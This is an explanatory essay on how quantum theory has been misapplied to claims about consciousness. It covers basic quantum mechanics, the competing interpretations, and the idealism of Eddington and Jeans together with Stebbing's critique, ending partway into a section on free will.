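# Misuses of quantum theory in claims about consciousness and mind

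## What quantum theory says and what it leaves open

Quantum mechanics is the theory physicists use to calculate how atoms, light and the particles inside atoms behave. It reached roughly its present form between 1925 and 1927, and since the end of that decade people, including some eminent physicists, have drawn conclusions about the mind from it. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, proposed in 1961 that a conscious observer physically changes the thing observed. In the 1990s the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness arises from quantum events inside brain cells. Since the 1970s popular writers have gone much further, claiming that quantum theory supports telepathy, healing by thought and a universe made of mind. Physicists mostly dismiss that literature as "quantum mysticism".

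The claims vary widely in quality. Judging them takes a little physics, most of which can be explained using a single electron as an example.

### One electron, two numbers

An electron has a property that physicists call spin. A magnet can test the spin along any axis, and the test always gives one of two results. Along the vertical axis the results are "up" and "down", with nothing in between. Before the test, physicists describe the electron by a quantum state, which they also call its wave function (strictly, a wave function is a quantum state written out as a function of position or some similar quantity). Take an electron in this state:

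|ψ⟩ = 0.8 |up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩

The brackets only mark what is inside them as a state. A weighted sum of states is called a superposition. The Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, converts the weights into probabilities that a laboratory can check. The probability of a result is the square of the size of its weight, which here gives 0.64 for up and 0.36 for down. These add up to 1. (The rule uses the "size" of a weight because weights are complex numbers in general.) Of ten thousand electrons prepared this way, about 6,400 will come out up, but for any single electron the rule gives only the probabilities.

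Turning the magnet on its side rules out the simplest form of the idea that each electron is already up or down and that 0.64 measures our ignorance. The sideways results are "right" and "left". |right⟩ is the sum of |up⟩ and |down⟩ divided by √2, and |left⟩ is their difference divided by √2. The weight of "right" in our state is therefore (0.8 + 0.6)/√2, about 0.99, and its probability is 0.98. If 64% of a batch of electrons really were up and 36% really were down, each would go right half the time when tested sideways, so the batch would split 50–50. The gap between 98% and 50% is easy to measure. It arises because the two weights combine before they are squared, an effect that physicists call interference.

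A superposition is an ordinary quantum state, though. If one tilts the magnet about 74 degrees from the vertical, in the right direction, the same electron gives the same result every time. Any state is a superposition when written in terms of some other set of states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* treats it as a plain error to divide states into superpositions and non-superpositions.

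The sideways test also illustrates the uncertainty relation. An electron that is certain to give "up" has an even chance of going right or left, and no state makes both the vertical and the sideways result certain. Position and momentum (mass times velocity) are related in the same way. If Δx is the spread in the results of position measurements on a given state and Δp is the spread for momentum, then

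Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the spread in velocity comes to at least some 600 kilometres per second. For a milligram of dust located to within a thousandth of a millimetre, it is far too small for any instrument to detect.

That formula contains no term for anyone's knowledge or attention. The impression that it describes an observer disturbing things comes partly from Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose views dominated the early discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Copenhagen Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Bohr spoke until the mid-1930s as if the apparatus disturbed the electron. He stopped when he saw that this suggests the electron has definite values before the measurement disturbs them. He later held that position and momentum have no well-defined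 meaning apart from an experimental arrangement that fixes one of them.

### Two rules for how a state changes

Left alone, a quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation,

iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩

in which H stands for the system's total energy. Two features of this equation matter for nearly everything that people later built on the theory. It is deterministic: the state now fixes the state at every later time. It is also linear, which means that it acts on each term of a superposition separately and leaves the weights as they were. If "up" would turn into A and "down" would turn into B, then 0.8 up plus 0.6 down turns into 0.8 A plus 0.6 B.

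After a measurement, physicists use a different rule. If the instrument has shown "up", they replace the old state with |up⟩, and a second vertical test will give "up" again. This replacement, called collapse, is abrupt and random, and the Schrödinger equation does not produce it.

The word "collapse" is used for two different ideas. One is that the quantum state records what someone knows or expects, and collapse is a revision of that record, much as the odds on a horse change when the race is over. The other is that the state is a physical thing and collapse is a physical jump. Paul Dirac, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1935 that measurement causes a jump in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that mixing the two ideas causes considerable confusion, and many arguments from physics to mind do mix them. A person's knowledge matters to collapse if the state is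 a record, but it does not act on the electron being measured. A physical collapse would require something to act on the electron, though there is no reason yet to think that it is knowledge.

### Entanglement and the measurement problem

Two particles can share a state that does not break up into a state for each. An example with the same two numbers is

0.8 |up⟩|up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|down⟩

This is an entangled state. If both particles meet a vertical magnet, their results always match. So far that is no stranger than a pair of gloves. But if both meet a sideways magnet they match 98% of the time, whereas a batch made up of 64% both-up pairs and 36% both-down pairs would match sideways only half the time. With suitable choices of axis the correlations go beyond anything that separate properties of the two particles could produce, even hidden ones, if no influence passes between them. The physicist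 John Bell proved this in 1964. (None of it allows anyone to send a message.)

Each particle on its own behaves as if it came from an ordinary mixed batch, with results split 64–36 vertically and 50–50 sideways. The 98% that a lone electron showed earlier now appears only in the joint results for the pair.

Now let the second member of the pair be a measuring instrument. A good instrument starts out ready, and its pointer ends up matching the spin:

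|up⟩|ready⟩ → |up⟩|reads up⟩

|down⟩|ready⟩ → |down⟩|reads down⟩

Feed it the electron from our example. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, there is only one thing that can come out:

0.8 |up⟩|reads up⟩ + 0.6 |down⟩|reads down⟩

That state contains no single reading, yet every actual instrument shows one, and this conflict is called the measurement problem. Having a person look at the dial does not solve it, because eyes and brains are also made of atoms and the equation applies to them too. The result is 0.8 times a state in which she sees "up" plus 0.6 times a state in which she sees "down".

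Nobody has found a size above which objects stop obeying the Schrödinger equation. Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti (2025), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, report interference in molecules of as many as 2,000 atoms. They also divide the measurement problem into parts, one of which has a good answer. Decoherence, the loss of observable interference when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings, explains why nobody sees the pointers on measuring devices interfere, but it leaves both terms of the superposition in place rather than selecting one.

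The problem does not hinder laboratory work. Physicists have to decide which things to treat with the quantum equation and which to treat as instruments that show results. Bell described their working habit as putting more into the quantum part when in doubt, until adding more makes no practical difference to the predictions. The 0.64 comes out the same wherever they make the division. So the theory can be extremely successful and still leave open what happens when someone measures a spin.

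### Five answers, and where a mind comes into them

Bell argued that either the quantum state is an incomplete description or the Schrödinger equation is not exactly right. One school rejects both options. The best-known interpretations describe the electron and its instrument as follows.

| Interpretation | What happens when the instrument tests the spin | Does it mention a mind? |
|---|---|---|
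| Copenhagen (Bohr's version) | The state is a symbolic tool for predicting readings of instruments, which physicists describe in ordinary classical terms, so there is nothing physical to collapse. | No |
| Many worlds | Both terms go on existing, one as a branch of the world in which the pointer reads up and the other as a branch in which it reads down. | No |
| De Broglie–Bohm | Particles have definite positions at all times, the wave function guides them, and their positions settle the reading. | No |
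| Physical collapse | A modified equation makes superpositions of large objects collapse at random, whether or not anyone is there. | No |
| QBism | The state expresses one person's degrees of belief about her own future experiences, and she revises it when an experience comes. | Yes |

"Copenhagen" is a loose label. Heisenberg brought the term into use in the 1950s, and people have since applied it to whatever they take the orthodox view to be, including views that give a conscious observer a special role. Bohr held no such view. Howard (2004), in *Who Invented the "Copenhagen Interpretation"?*, points out that Bohr never mentioned collapse, gave the observer's subjectivity no fundamental role, and preferred to write of "agencies of observation", by which he meant apparatus.

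Heisenberg's use of the word "subjective" is easy to misread. In *Physics and Philosophy* (1958), he wrote that descriptions of atomic events contain a subjective element because the observer built the measuring device. He was referring to the design of experiments when he wrote that we observe "nature exposed to our method of questioning". In a passage from his 1929 lectures, reproduced by Today in Science History, he allowed the observing system to be a photographic plate. The word "observer" in physics covers anything that registers a result, and many bad arguments begin when people forget this.

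QBism is the real exception. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) explains that the name began as short for Quantum Bayesianism, but that proponents now treat it as a name in its own right. A QBist takes the 0.64 to be a particular person's degree of confidence that she will see "up". A measurement is any action she takes on the world, and its outcome is her resulting experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory* explains that collapse is therefore a change in her beliefs, with no accompanying physical jump. Critics have called this solipsism. The physicist David Mermin, a convert to QBism, answers that he is as sure of other people's experiences as he is of anything, and that science is the search for what people's private worlds have in common.

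QBism puts experience at the centre of what quantum theory is about, but it does not make experience a force that acts on electrons. Closer To Truth's *QBism's Primitive Participatory Experience* notes that QBism takes agents and experiences as given and offers no theory of consciousness.

Another position, which Wigner put forward in his 1961 paper, does give the mind a physical role. On this consciousness-collapse view, conscious observation collapses the wave function. The view has never had a large following. For the theory's centenary in 2025, the journal *Nature* wrote to 15,582 physicists and received 1,101 replies. Of those who replied, 36% favoured Copenhagen, 17% an approach based on information (the family that includes QBism), 15% many worlds and 7% de Broglie–Bohm, according to Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* (2025).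 On a question about observers, 9% answered that an observer must be conscious, 56% that interaction with a large-scale environment is enough, and 28% that no observer is necessary, according to the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*.

Those figures are a rough guide to physicists' views. Only 7% of the physicists who received the questionnaire returned it, and more than half of those who chose Copenhagen said they had little confidence in their choice. The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin told Gizmodo that the survey's categories invited contradictory answers. Even so, most of the physicists who replied do not accept the common claim that physics has discovered a role for consciousness.

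Statements of that kind also call for care because several interpretations make the same predictions. Many worlds, QBism, Bohr's view and de Broglie–Bohm (in its usual form) all give 0.64 for our electron, and they agree on every other ordinary experiment. An experiment that confirms the 0.64 is therefore evidence for quantum theory, but not for one of these interpretations over the others. Physical-collapse theories alter the equation, so they make different predictions.

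### Three claims that people run together

Writers on quantum theory and the mind often move among three theses without marking the moves.

The thesis that *consciousness is fundamental* concerns what exists. One form of it is idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. An idealist can accept all of physics, including the 0.64 figure, and add that electrons are ultimately mental, so measurements of spins could not easily support or refute this view.

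The standard example of the thesis that *consciousness causes physical events* is collapse by observation. Some versions of the thesis have testable consequences, such as electrons behaving differently when somebody watches. The thesis doesn't follow from consciousness being fundamental, since a fundamental thing need not affect electrons, and it might be true even if consciousness first appeared with animals.

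The thesis that *the brain uses quantum effects* is a biological claim with a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that quantum events occur and have effects in the brain, as they do in all matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) finds no reasonable doubt about this, and chemistry depends on such events. The strong form, which is disputed, is that they make a difference to the brain activity that goes with thinking and feeling. Even if they do, it would not follow that consciousness is fundamental or that it collapses quantum states. A quantum computer depends on superposition, but hardly anyone concludes that it has experiences.

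People go wrong when they use evidence for one claim to support a different one. For example, someone reads that a protein found in neurons shows a quantum effect, recalls hearing that observation changes the behaviour of particles, and concludes that mind underlies matter. The protein finding is about the brain. The remark about observation is about causation, if it means anything more than that instruments interact with what they measure. The conclusion is a separate claim about what exists.

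Since the early 1990s, several groups have used the mathematics of quantum theory in psychology, which can look like a fourth claim. For instance, they model cases where people answer two questions differently depending on which comes first. The models use operations whose order matters, just as it matters whether a spin is tested vertically or sideways first. They require no claim about electrons in the brain, and there is nothing wrong with using the mathematics this way as long as nobody later reads such a claim into it.

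### What counts as misuse

An argument misuses quantum theory when it presents the theory as a reason to believe a claim about the mind that the theory does not support. The claim might still be true. For example, there may be good arguments for idealism that don't rely on physics. Speculation is not misuse if the speculator distinguishes established physics from their own additions.

The clearest cases are those that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consciousness sets aside before it starts on serious proposals. In them, writers use words like "entanglement" and "collapse" in a purely narrative way, with no attention to how physicists define them or to whether they apply to the case at hand. Harder cases get some of the physics right. Four questions help to sort them:

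1. Is the premise a result of quantum theory, or does it belong to one interpretation of the theory?
2. Does the conclusion follow from the premise?
3. Would the argument be any weaker without the quantum vocabulary?
4. Has anyone checked a prediction that the claim makes?

The suggestion that two close friends whose moods rise and fall together are "entangled" does not follow from quantum theory, even though entanglement is a result of the theory that every interpretation has to accommodate. Matching results are not enough for entanglement, as the gloves show. The entangled pair differed from the gloves in how often its members matched in a second, sideways test, and nobody has said what that test would be for a mood. Shared news, shared weather and long acquaintance would be enough to explain the matching moods. The word "correlated" fits the evidence equally well, and "entangled" adds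 no predictions.

Penrose and Hameroff's proposal, by contrast, rests on Penrose's view that quantum theory needs changing and that gravity makes superpositions collapse. This premise is not a result of quantum theory, and they do not present it as one. They name the brain structures where they think the collapse happens. The proposal may well be wrong, but physicists and biologists can test it.

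The fourth question, whether a claim has made successful predictions of its own, calls for some restraint. Many worlds and QBism have made none either, and it would be odd to require them of a philosophical view about consciousness when nobody requires them of those interpretations. A "no" is a strong objection to saying that science has proved the claim, but a much weaker one to offering the claim as one of several interpretations that quantum theory permits.

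## From the abstractness of physics to a world made of mind

Around 1930 two British scientists, Arthur Eddington and James Jeans, told a very large public that modern physics favours idealism. Physicists by then described matter by equations and instrument readings, and no longer offered a picture of what it was like. Both men argued from this abstractness, not from collapse or the role of the observer. Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer who had helped to confirm Einstein's theory of gravitation at the solar eclipse of 1919, concluded that the world consists of "mind-stuff". Jeans, a mathematical physicist who had turned to the study of stars, concluded that the world resembles the thought of a mathematician.

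Eddington's *The nature of the physical world* (1928) reworked lectures he had given in Edinburgh between January and March 1927. Jeans's *The Mysterious Universe* followed in November 1930. According to Helsing (2020), in *James Jeans and The Mysterious Universe*, it sold 70,000 copies in Britain by the end of that year, whereas Eddington's book took more than a year to sell about 10,000. Academic philosophers in Britain had mostly abandoned idealism by then, so Eddington and Jeans were offering new grounds for an unfashionable view.

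### Two tables and an elephant

Eddington began by saying he had sat down to write at two tables. One was the familiar table, which is coloured, lasting and above all substantial. The other was the table physicists describe, which is mostly empty space where electric charges rush about. Together the charges fill less than a million-millionth of its bulk. This table holds up a sheet of paper because its particles keep striking the paper from below. He wrote that, according to physics, only the second table is "really there", though physics would never get rid of the first.

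The idea that atoms are mostly empty dates from 1911, when Ernest Rutherford showed that an atom's positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus. In quantum mechanics, which came later, an electron in an atom has a wave function that spreads through the atom's whole volume, so "specks in a void" is a poor description. Quantum theory also helps to explain the solidity that Eddington's second table seemed to lack, including why an elbow does not sink into it. The exclusion principle forbids two electrons from sharing the same state, and Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard showed in 1967 that bulk matter depends on this rule for its stability.

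Eddington's more serious argument starts from an examination question about a two-ton elephant sliding down a grassy 60-degree slope. A student uses the readings of a weighing machine and a protractor, along with a number for the friction of the turf, to calculate a reading on a watch. The elephant's bulk and greyness are either left out or represented by more readings, from calipers and a light meter. He concluded that the whole subject matter of exact science consists of "pointer readings and similar indications".

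He added that the definitions are circular. Einstein's law of gravitation is about quantities called potentials. Physicists calculate potentials from the intervals between events, and they measure intervals with scales and clocks. Scales and clocks are made of matter, which for this purpose is whatever has mass, momentum and stress. Einstein's theory expresses those three in terms of potentials. A physicist who follows these definitions never learns what any of these things is in itself.

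Set out in steps, the argument from there to mind is as follows.

1. Physicists know objects only through measurements and the equations that link one measurement with another.
2. This leaves open what the measured things are in themselves, which Eddington called the background of the readings.
3. In one case a person knows more than readings. Instruments show her brain as a collection of atoms and fields, but she also knows it from within, as thought and feeling.
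4. So the background of the readings taken from a living brain is mental.
5. Nobody has any other clue to the background, and it is reasonable to expect that it has a similar nature everywhere.

Eddington concluded that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff", but he immediately qualified this. By "mind" he did not exactly mean mind, and he thought that mind-stuff rises to consciousness only here and there. The rest, including a table, does not think, but it is something indefinite that is continuous with our mental nature.

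The first two steps are plausible, and many philosophers who reject the conclusion accept them. The fourth is disputable, because a materialist can say that introspection is one more way of detecting brain processes and shows no more of their inner nature than a brain scan does. The fifth is the weakest, because it generalizes from living human brains, which are very unusual pieces of matter, to stones and starlight. Eddington considered the suggestion that the background is "neutral stuff", neither mental nor physical, and rejected it because he held that our only approach to the background is through our own minds. But our being able to inspect only one part of the world is poor evidence that the other parts are like it.

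Eddington also asked in the book what makes the world actual. He imagined a Utopia with better stars, cities and animals, which obeys every law of nature but does not exist. A physicist could not tell from the laws alone that Utopia is unreal, because its objects act on one another as the laws require. Eddington argued that the real world is different because consciousness interacts with it. The summary in the Gifford Archives treats this as a crucial step, since it makes the power to affect a mind one of matter's objective properties. Yet Eddington claimed only that actual things are "knowable to mind", not that a universe without minds would be no more real than Utopia. A materialist can accept this claim, since things that minds can know need not consist of mind.

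### How much of this is quantum theory

The argument from the abstractness of physics to a world made of mind depends very little on quantum theory. When the instrument in the first section tests a spin and its pointer reads up, the physicist has a pointer reading, and she has the same kind of thing when a weighing machine shows two tons for an elephant. Newton's mechanics also connects such readings with one another.

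In his preface, Eddington traced "the idealistic tinge" in his thinking to his mathematical work on relativity. He described his position as practically the one that the mathematician W. K. Clifford had urged in 1875, fifty years before quantum mechanics. The timing of the lectures fits this account, since they ended in March 1927 and Heisenberg published the uncertainty relation later that spring.

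In one passage, quantum theory even counts against Eddington's view. He believed that many laws of physics, including the conservation of energy, hold because of how the mind selects what to treat as a thing. He saw no sign of this in the quantum laws. He noticed that the laws the mind had put into nature were continuous, whereas quantum theory deals in whole units and seemed "foreign to any scheme" that people would unconsciously impose. He suggested that physicists might at last have met something in nature that was not of their own making, but added that he scarcely knew what to think.

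Only one of the four main points in Eddington's own summary of his philosophy draws on quantum theory, namely the claim that strict causality has gone, which he used to make room for free will. The case for the other three would be the same if atoms obeyed Newton's laws. Eddington himself wrote that it might seem "unnecessarily portentous" to invoke relativity and quantum theory for such a conclusion. His defence was that the new physics had changed physicists' attitude. Victorian physicists thought they knew what atoms were (tiny billiard balls), which made it hard to see how atoms could think. That difficulty disappeared once physicists stopped claiming to know what atoms are in themselves. This is a reasonable point about billiard-ball materialism, but removing an obstacle to idealism does much less to support it than giving a reason to believe it.

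### Jeans's mathematician

Jeans also started from the abstractness of physics, but he asked why its equations work at all, while Eddington asked what lies behind them. Jeans's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Attempts to explain nature by mechanical models have failed, and only mathematical descriptions succeed.
2. The mathematics that succeeds is pure mathematics, which mathematicians worked out without much help from experience.
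3. So they cannot have copied it from nature, and its fit with nature needs another explanation.
4. The best explanation is that the universe is the work of something that thinks as pure mathematicians do.
5. A universe of thought must have begun in an act of thought.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Jeans wrote that nature seems "very conversant with the rules of pure mathematics", which mathematicians had drawn from "their own inner consciousness"; Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir James Jeans* places the sentence on page 113 of the 1930 edition. MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, quotes the fourth step: "the Great Architect of the Universe now begins to appear as a pure mathematician." A review in The Spectator of 15 November 1930 quotes the fifth, in which Jeans placed the creator outside time and space, as a painter is outside his canvas, and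 thought that the finiteness of time and space almost compels us to picture creation as an act of thought.

Jeans compared the objects of physics to the shadows in Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the world. A week later, another contributor to The Spectator (1930) explained that Jeans reasoned that shadows which make mathematical sense must copy an original, and took that original to be the working of God's mind.

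Jeans's argument relies on quantum theory more than Eddington's does. The wave function of two electrons depends on six numbers, three for the position of each, so nobody can picture it as a wave in ordinary space. In 1930 that was a good reason to doubt that physicists would ever return to models of wheels and springs. It was not conclusive, because the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation restores particles with definite positions, although it keeps the wave function. The curved space of relativity supported Jeans's argument equally well. The observation that nature follows mathematical laws is also far older than either theory. Galileo wrote in 1623 that the book of nature is written in the language of mathematics.

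An obvious objection is that people see mathematics everywhere because they look at everything mathematically. The Spectator of 29 November 1930 ran a mock Socratic dialogue on this point, in which Socrates recalls Kant's comparison with blue spectacles. Glaucon fairly replies that a rose still looks different from a delphinium through blue spectacles, and likewise things may behave in many different ways even if all of them look mathematical. Jeans claimed that nature follows one particular type of mathematics, the pure type, and that could be a discovery.

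Some of that supposedly pure mathematics came from physical problems. Mathematicians developed calculus largely to deal with motion, and geometry began with measuring land. Jeans did have some striking cases on his side, including one he had misjudged himself. According to MacTutor, he said in 1910, when discussing a university syllabus, that group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, "will never be of any use in physics". By 1930 physicists were using it to work out the spectra of atoms.

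Such cases do need explaining, but mathematicians study an enormous number of structures and physicists keep the few that fit. Any world with regularities could also be described mathematically. Eugene Wigner, who helped to bring group theory into quantum physics, argued in a well-known 1960 essay that the usefulness of mathematics in physics is close to a miracle, but did not explain it. Bertrand Russell remarked in *The Scientific Outlook* (1931) that Eddington deduced religion from the fact that atoms do not obey mathematical laws, while Jeans deduced it from the fact that they do.

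Jeans himself later gave a reason for caution. In *Physics and Philosophy II*, he supposed that two different models each predicted every phenomenon perfectly. Nobody could then choose between them, so nobody could claim that either represented reality. His examples were nineteenth-century mechanical models, but the reasoning seems to apply just as well to the hypothesis that the universe is a thought, which predicts nothing that ordinary physics does not.

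Some critics were hostile. Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the physicist Herbert Dingle admired Jeans's explanations of physics but complained, as Helsing relates, that a writer with so many readers had a duty to stay within the bounds of science. The philosopher C. E. M. Joad had some sympathy with both physicists, but in *Modern Science and Religion* (*The Philosopher*, 1931) he thought modern physics was misapplied when used to make the physical world seem less objective than the world of religious or artistic experience.

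### Stebbing on "solid"

The most thorough reply was *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937) by Susan Stebbing, a logician at Bedford College in London and the first woman in Britain to hold a full professorship of philosophy. Stebbing accepted the physics. In a passage quoted in Reynolds (2017), *Popular Theology from Popular Scientists*, she even praised the two men for making it clear to ordinary readers that physics had moved on from the machine-like universe of the Victorians. But she objected to the language in which they drew conclusions from the physics.

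Eddington wrote that a scientific man has difficulty walking through a door, because the plank he must step on "has no solidity of substance" and treading on it is like treading on a swarm of flies. In her best-known example, Susan Stebbing replied that this is nonsense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susan Stebbing* (2017) explains her point, "solid" just means having properties such as those of a plank. People learn the word from planks and stones, and they use it to contrast these with water, smoke or a swarm of flies. Someone who says that planks are not solid removes the examples that gave the word its meaning, so there is no longer any sense in which something could be solid or not.

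A defender of Eddington can say that ordinary people also believed that matter fills solid things without gaps. If so, Rutherford proved them wrong, but the word "solid" can still apply to a plank after they give up that belief. A reader who puts a magnifying glass to a newspaper photograph and finds separate dots of ink is still looking at a picture, and has learned how it works. In the same way, physicists who study the gaps between atomic nuclei are finding out what the solidity of a plank consists in.

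Eddington's claim that there are two tables, one familiar and one scientific, is no more convincing. According to West, in *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist*, Stebbing thought it absurd to ask how the tables are related, because the question assumes that there are two of them. She also pointed out that Eddington was inconsistent about which one is real. In some passages physics shows the familiar table to be an illusion, and in others the scientific table is only a shadow of the familiar one. On her view, there is one table, and a physicist considers some of its properties in isolation from the rest. That procedure has always made physics abstract without making tables abstract. Stebbing reported that preachers were nevertheless telling their congregations that science had shown the chairs they sat on to be abstract.

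She also gave her own account of entering a room, in which the curtains are blue, she bruises her leg on the hard edge of a heavy table, and a rose has soft petals and a scent. This account is accurate, and no discovery about electrons would require her to retract any of it.

These criticisms refute the claims about the swarm of flies and the duplicate furniture. They are less effective against the five-step argument above, which doesn't depend on calling planks insubstantial. Her remark about isolated properties is the useful one there. If physicists select certain properties and set the others aside, then physics is an incomplete description, as Eddington said. But the omission of something from physics is no evidence that it is mental. The smell of the rose is one omission, and there may be others that resemble neither smells nor thoughts.

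### Eddington answers

Eddington replied on 10 November 1938 in a talk to the Moral Sciences Club, the philosophy society at Cambridge. He never published the talk. West transcribed the minutes, which show that Eddington was irritated but willing to concede some points.

Eddington disagreed with Stebbing's claim that "exact thought cannot be conveyed in inexact language". He complained that she had focused on remarks meant to help beginners and neglected sentences that he had rewritten many times. He thought that most inquiries begin with an absurd question, and that the right time to formulate it properly is at the end. He also rejected the idea that physicists are not concerned with chairs, pointing out that London's transport board had consulted physicists when it wanted better bus seats. He spoke of a familiar chair and a scientific chair, and said that Stebbing instead had a familiar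 chair and a "NOT-chair".

A Mr Watson (probably the physicist W. H. Watson, as West suggests) asked Eddington whether the board had installed chairs or structures of chairs in the buses. Eddington answered that a person concerned with the structure of a chair is surely concerned with the chair. This answer is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a scientific chair exists alongside the familiar one. If physicists study the structure of the thing that passengers sit on, there is only one chair, and Stebbing was right about the tables.

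Eddington had already moved some way towards her position in *New Pathways in Science* (1935), where he wrote of two stories instead of two worlds. He told the club that modern quantum theory "analyses our knowledge, not the universe, into elements", and that what physicists know of the world is its structure. Watson asked why the familiar story was not just an inaccurate version of the scientific one. Eddington replied that people know of consciousness, which the scientific story does not represent, and so he kept the part of his argument that did not depend on the two tables.

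Historians have recently returned to the exchange. West sees Eddington as torn between saying that physics tells us what things are really like and denying that it tells us everything. Some scholars have compared his later view with Kant's distinction between things as they appear and things in themselves. West reports that he and Matyáš Moravec find it closer to the view of Henri Bergson, the French philosopher who held that introspection reaches a reality behind the symbols of science. Adam Tuboly groups Stebbing with Joad and the physicist-philosopher Philipp Frank as critics of the philosophy in popular physics. Frederique Janssen-Lauret stresses that Eddington meant his two tables literally, so Stebbing was attacking a doctrine as well as a figure of speech. Janssen-Lauret and West both argue that Stebbing's book contains an original philosophy of science as well as criticism.

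They also describe how contemporaries treated the book's author. In the minutes she is "Miss Stebbing", although she was a professor. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who largely agreed with the book, compared her satisfaction in writing it to that of a housewife after spring-cleaning. According to an older story, she single-handedly destroyed the reputations of Eddington and Jeans. Reynolds rejects this as too simple and points out that theologians kept reading Eddington after the war.

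### Structure without idealism

Eddington told the club that he had learned from Russell to describe scientific knowledge as knowledge of structure. Two things have the same structure when one can pair off their parts so that the relations between the parts match, as the notes in a score match the sounds of a performance. Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics gives structural knowledge of the world outside the mind. He too thought that people know some events in their own brains directly, as perceptions, and Eddington quoted him at length on this. But Russell held that the basic events are neutral rather than mental, and that minds and electrons are different groupings of them. Two people can therefore agree on the physics, and on how little it reveals, and still disagree about idealism.

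The mathematician Max Newman pointed out a problem with the structural thesis in 1928. Suppose physicists know only that some relations among things form a certain pattern. Given enough things, one can always define relations among them that form that pattern, just as one can seat any hundred people according to any plan for a hundred guests. Physicists would then know nothing about the world except how many things it contains. Russell admitted the mistake. To avoid the problem, one has to say something about which relations are meant, for example that they are causal.

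With that repair, the thesis is still widely held. Physicists find out how things act on one another and on instruments, but there may be more to what those things are. Philip Goff and other philosophers who think some form of consciousness is present throughout nature have recently revived Eddington's proposal that what physics leaves out is mental. Others propose Russell's neutral events or unobservable physical properties instead, and some deny that physics leaves anything out. As with idealism in general, measurements on electrons cannot settle the debate.

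### Planck, Einstein and Schrödinger

Eddington and Jeans are now quoted less often on this subject than three physicists who helped to create quantum theory. Max Planck, who introduced the quantum of energy in 1900, gave an interview to the science writer J. W. N. Sullivan that appeared in *The Observer* on 25 January 1931. Sullivan asked whether matter and its laws could explain consciousness. Planck said no, and went on: "I regard consciousness as fundamental. I regard matter as derivative from consciousness." His reason was that everything people talk about, or regard as existing, presupposes consciousness. This is an old philosophical argument, and he did not appeal to quantum theory in making it. The argument also has a gap, because the fact that nobody can talk about the moon without being conscious does not show that the moon derives from consciousness.

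It is also unclear how far Planck meant to go. In *Where Is Science Going?*, which appeared in English in 1932, he wrote that one foundation of science is the belief that a real outer world exists independently of our knowing it. The interview and the book are compatible if he meant in the interview only that all knowledge starts from experience, though "derivative" is an odd word for that. Another popular quotation, in which Planck calls a conscious and intelligent mind the ground of all matter, comes from a lecture he gave in Florence in 1944. The German word translated as "mind" is *Geist*, which also means "spirit", and Planck was speaking of God.

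The same 1932 book ends with a conversation between Planck, Einstein and the translator, James Murphy. When Murphy brought up the view, then associated with English physicists, that the outer world derives from consciousness, Einstein answered, "No physicist believes that. Otherwise he wouldn't be a physicist." He added that one should distinguish literary fashion from scientific statements, and asked why anyone would bother to look at the stars without believing they were there. Einstein was wrong about what his colleagues believed. Eddington had written that the substratum of everything is mental, and Planck had told a newspaper much the same. Einstein's claim is more defensible if he meant that physicists take an independent world for granted in their work.

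Erwin Schrödinger, whose equation appears in the first section, went further than Planck. In an interview that *The Observer* printed on 11 January 1931, he told Sullivan that consciousness is "absolutely fundamental" and that physical terms cannot account for it. He also believed that there is only one consciousness, which merely appears to be many. He took this from Vedanta, the Indian philosophical tradition based on the Upanishads, in which each person's self is identical with the one ultimate reality.

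Schrödinger set out this belief in an essay of 1925, some months before he found his equation, so he cannot have inferred it from wave mechanics. In the epilogue to *What Is Life?* (1944), he called it his own subjective view and argued from the premise that the body works as a mechanism governed by the laws of nature, with quantum chance playing no important part in its actions. He eventually published the 1925 essay in *My View of the World* (1961). He explained in the foreword that he had left out wave mechanics and indeterminacy, which readers might expect from a physicist, because he did not think they had as much to do with a philosophical view of the world as people supposed. In *Mind and Matter* (1958), he rejected the claim that recent physics had broken down the barrier between subject and object, because he thought no such barrier had ever existed.

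## From indeterminacy to free will

Schrödinger thought that quantum indeterminism had little bearing on the philosophy of mind. Many of his colleagues disagreed, because indeterminism seemed to remove an old threat to free will. If the laws of physics and the present state of the world fix everything that happens next, they fix what a person's hand will do tomorrow, however long she deliberates tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first attempts to relate quantum theory to consciousness to this worry.

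The argument usually runs as follows.

1. Nothing fixes in advance how a single atomic event will turn out.
2. Some atomic events in the brain make a difference to what a person does.
3. So physics does not fix what she does.
4. So her will can settle what physics leaves open.

The second step is a claim about biology that might be true. The fourth does not follow from the third, because an outcome that physics leaves undetermined might not be determined by anything else.

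### Eddington's second thoughts

Eddington gave the argument its first wide audience and revised it for a dozen years. The Information Philosopher's *Arthur Stanley Eddington* reprints the main passages. In his Edinburgh lectures of early 1927, he said that physics was "no longer pledged to a scheme of deterministic law" and that physicists were indifferent to the matter. The printed version of 1928 took account of the uncertainty relation. In it he was openly hostile to determinism and wrote that science "withdraws its moral opposition to freewill". This is weaker than saying that science supports free will. He already saw a difficulty, because he thought it as far beneath the dignity of the mind to be at the mercy of uncaused impulses as to merely record a dictated sequence of thoughts.

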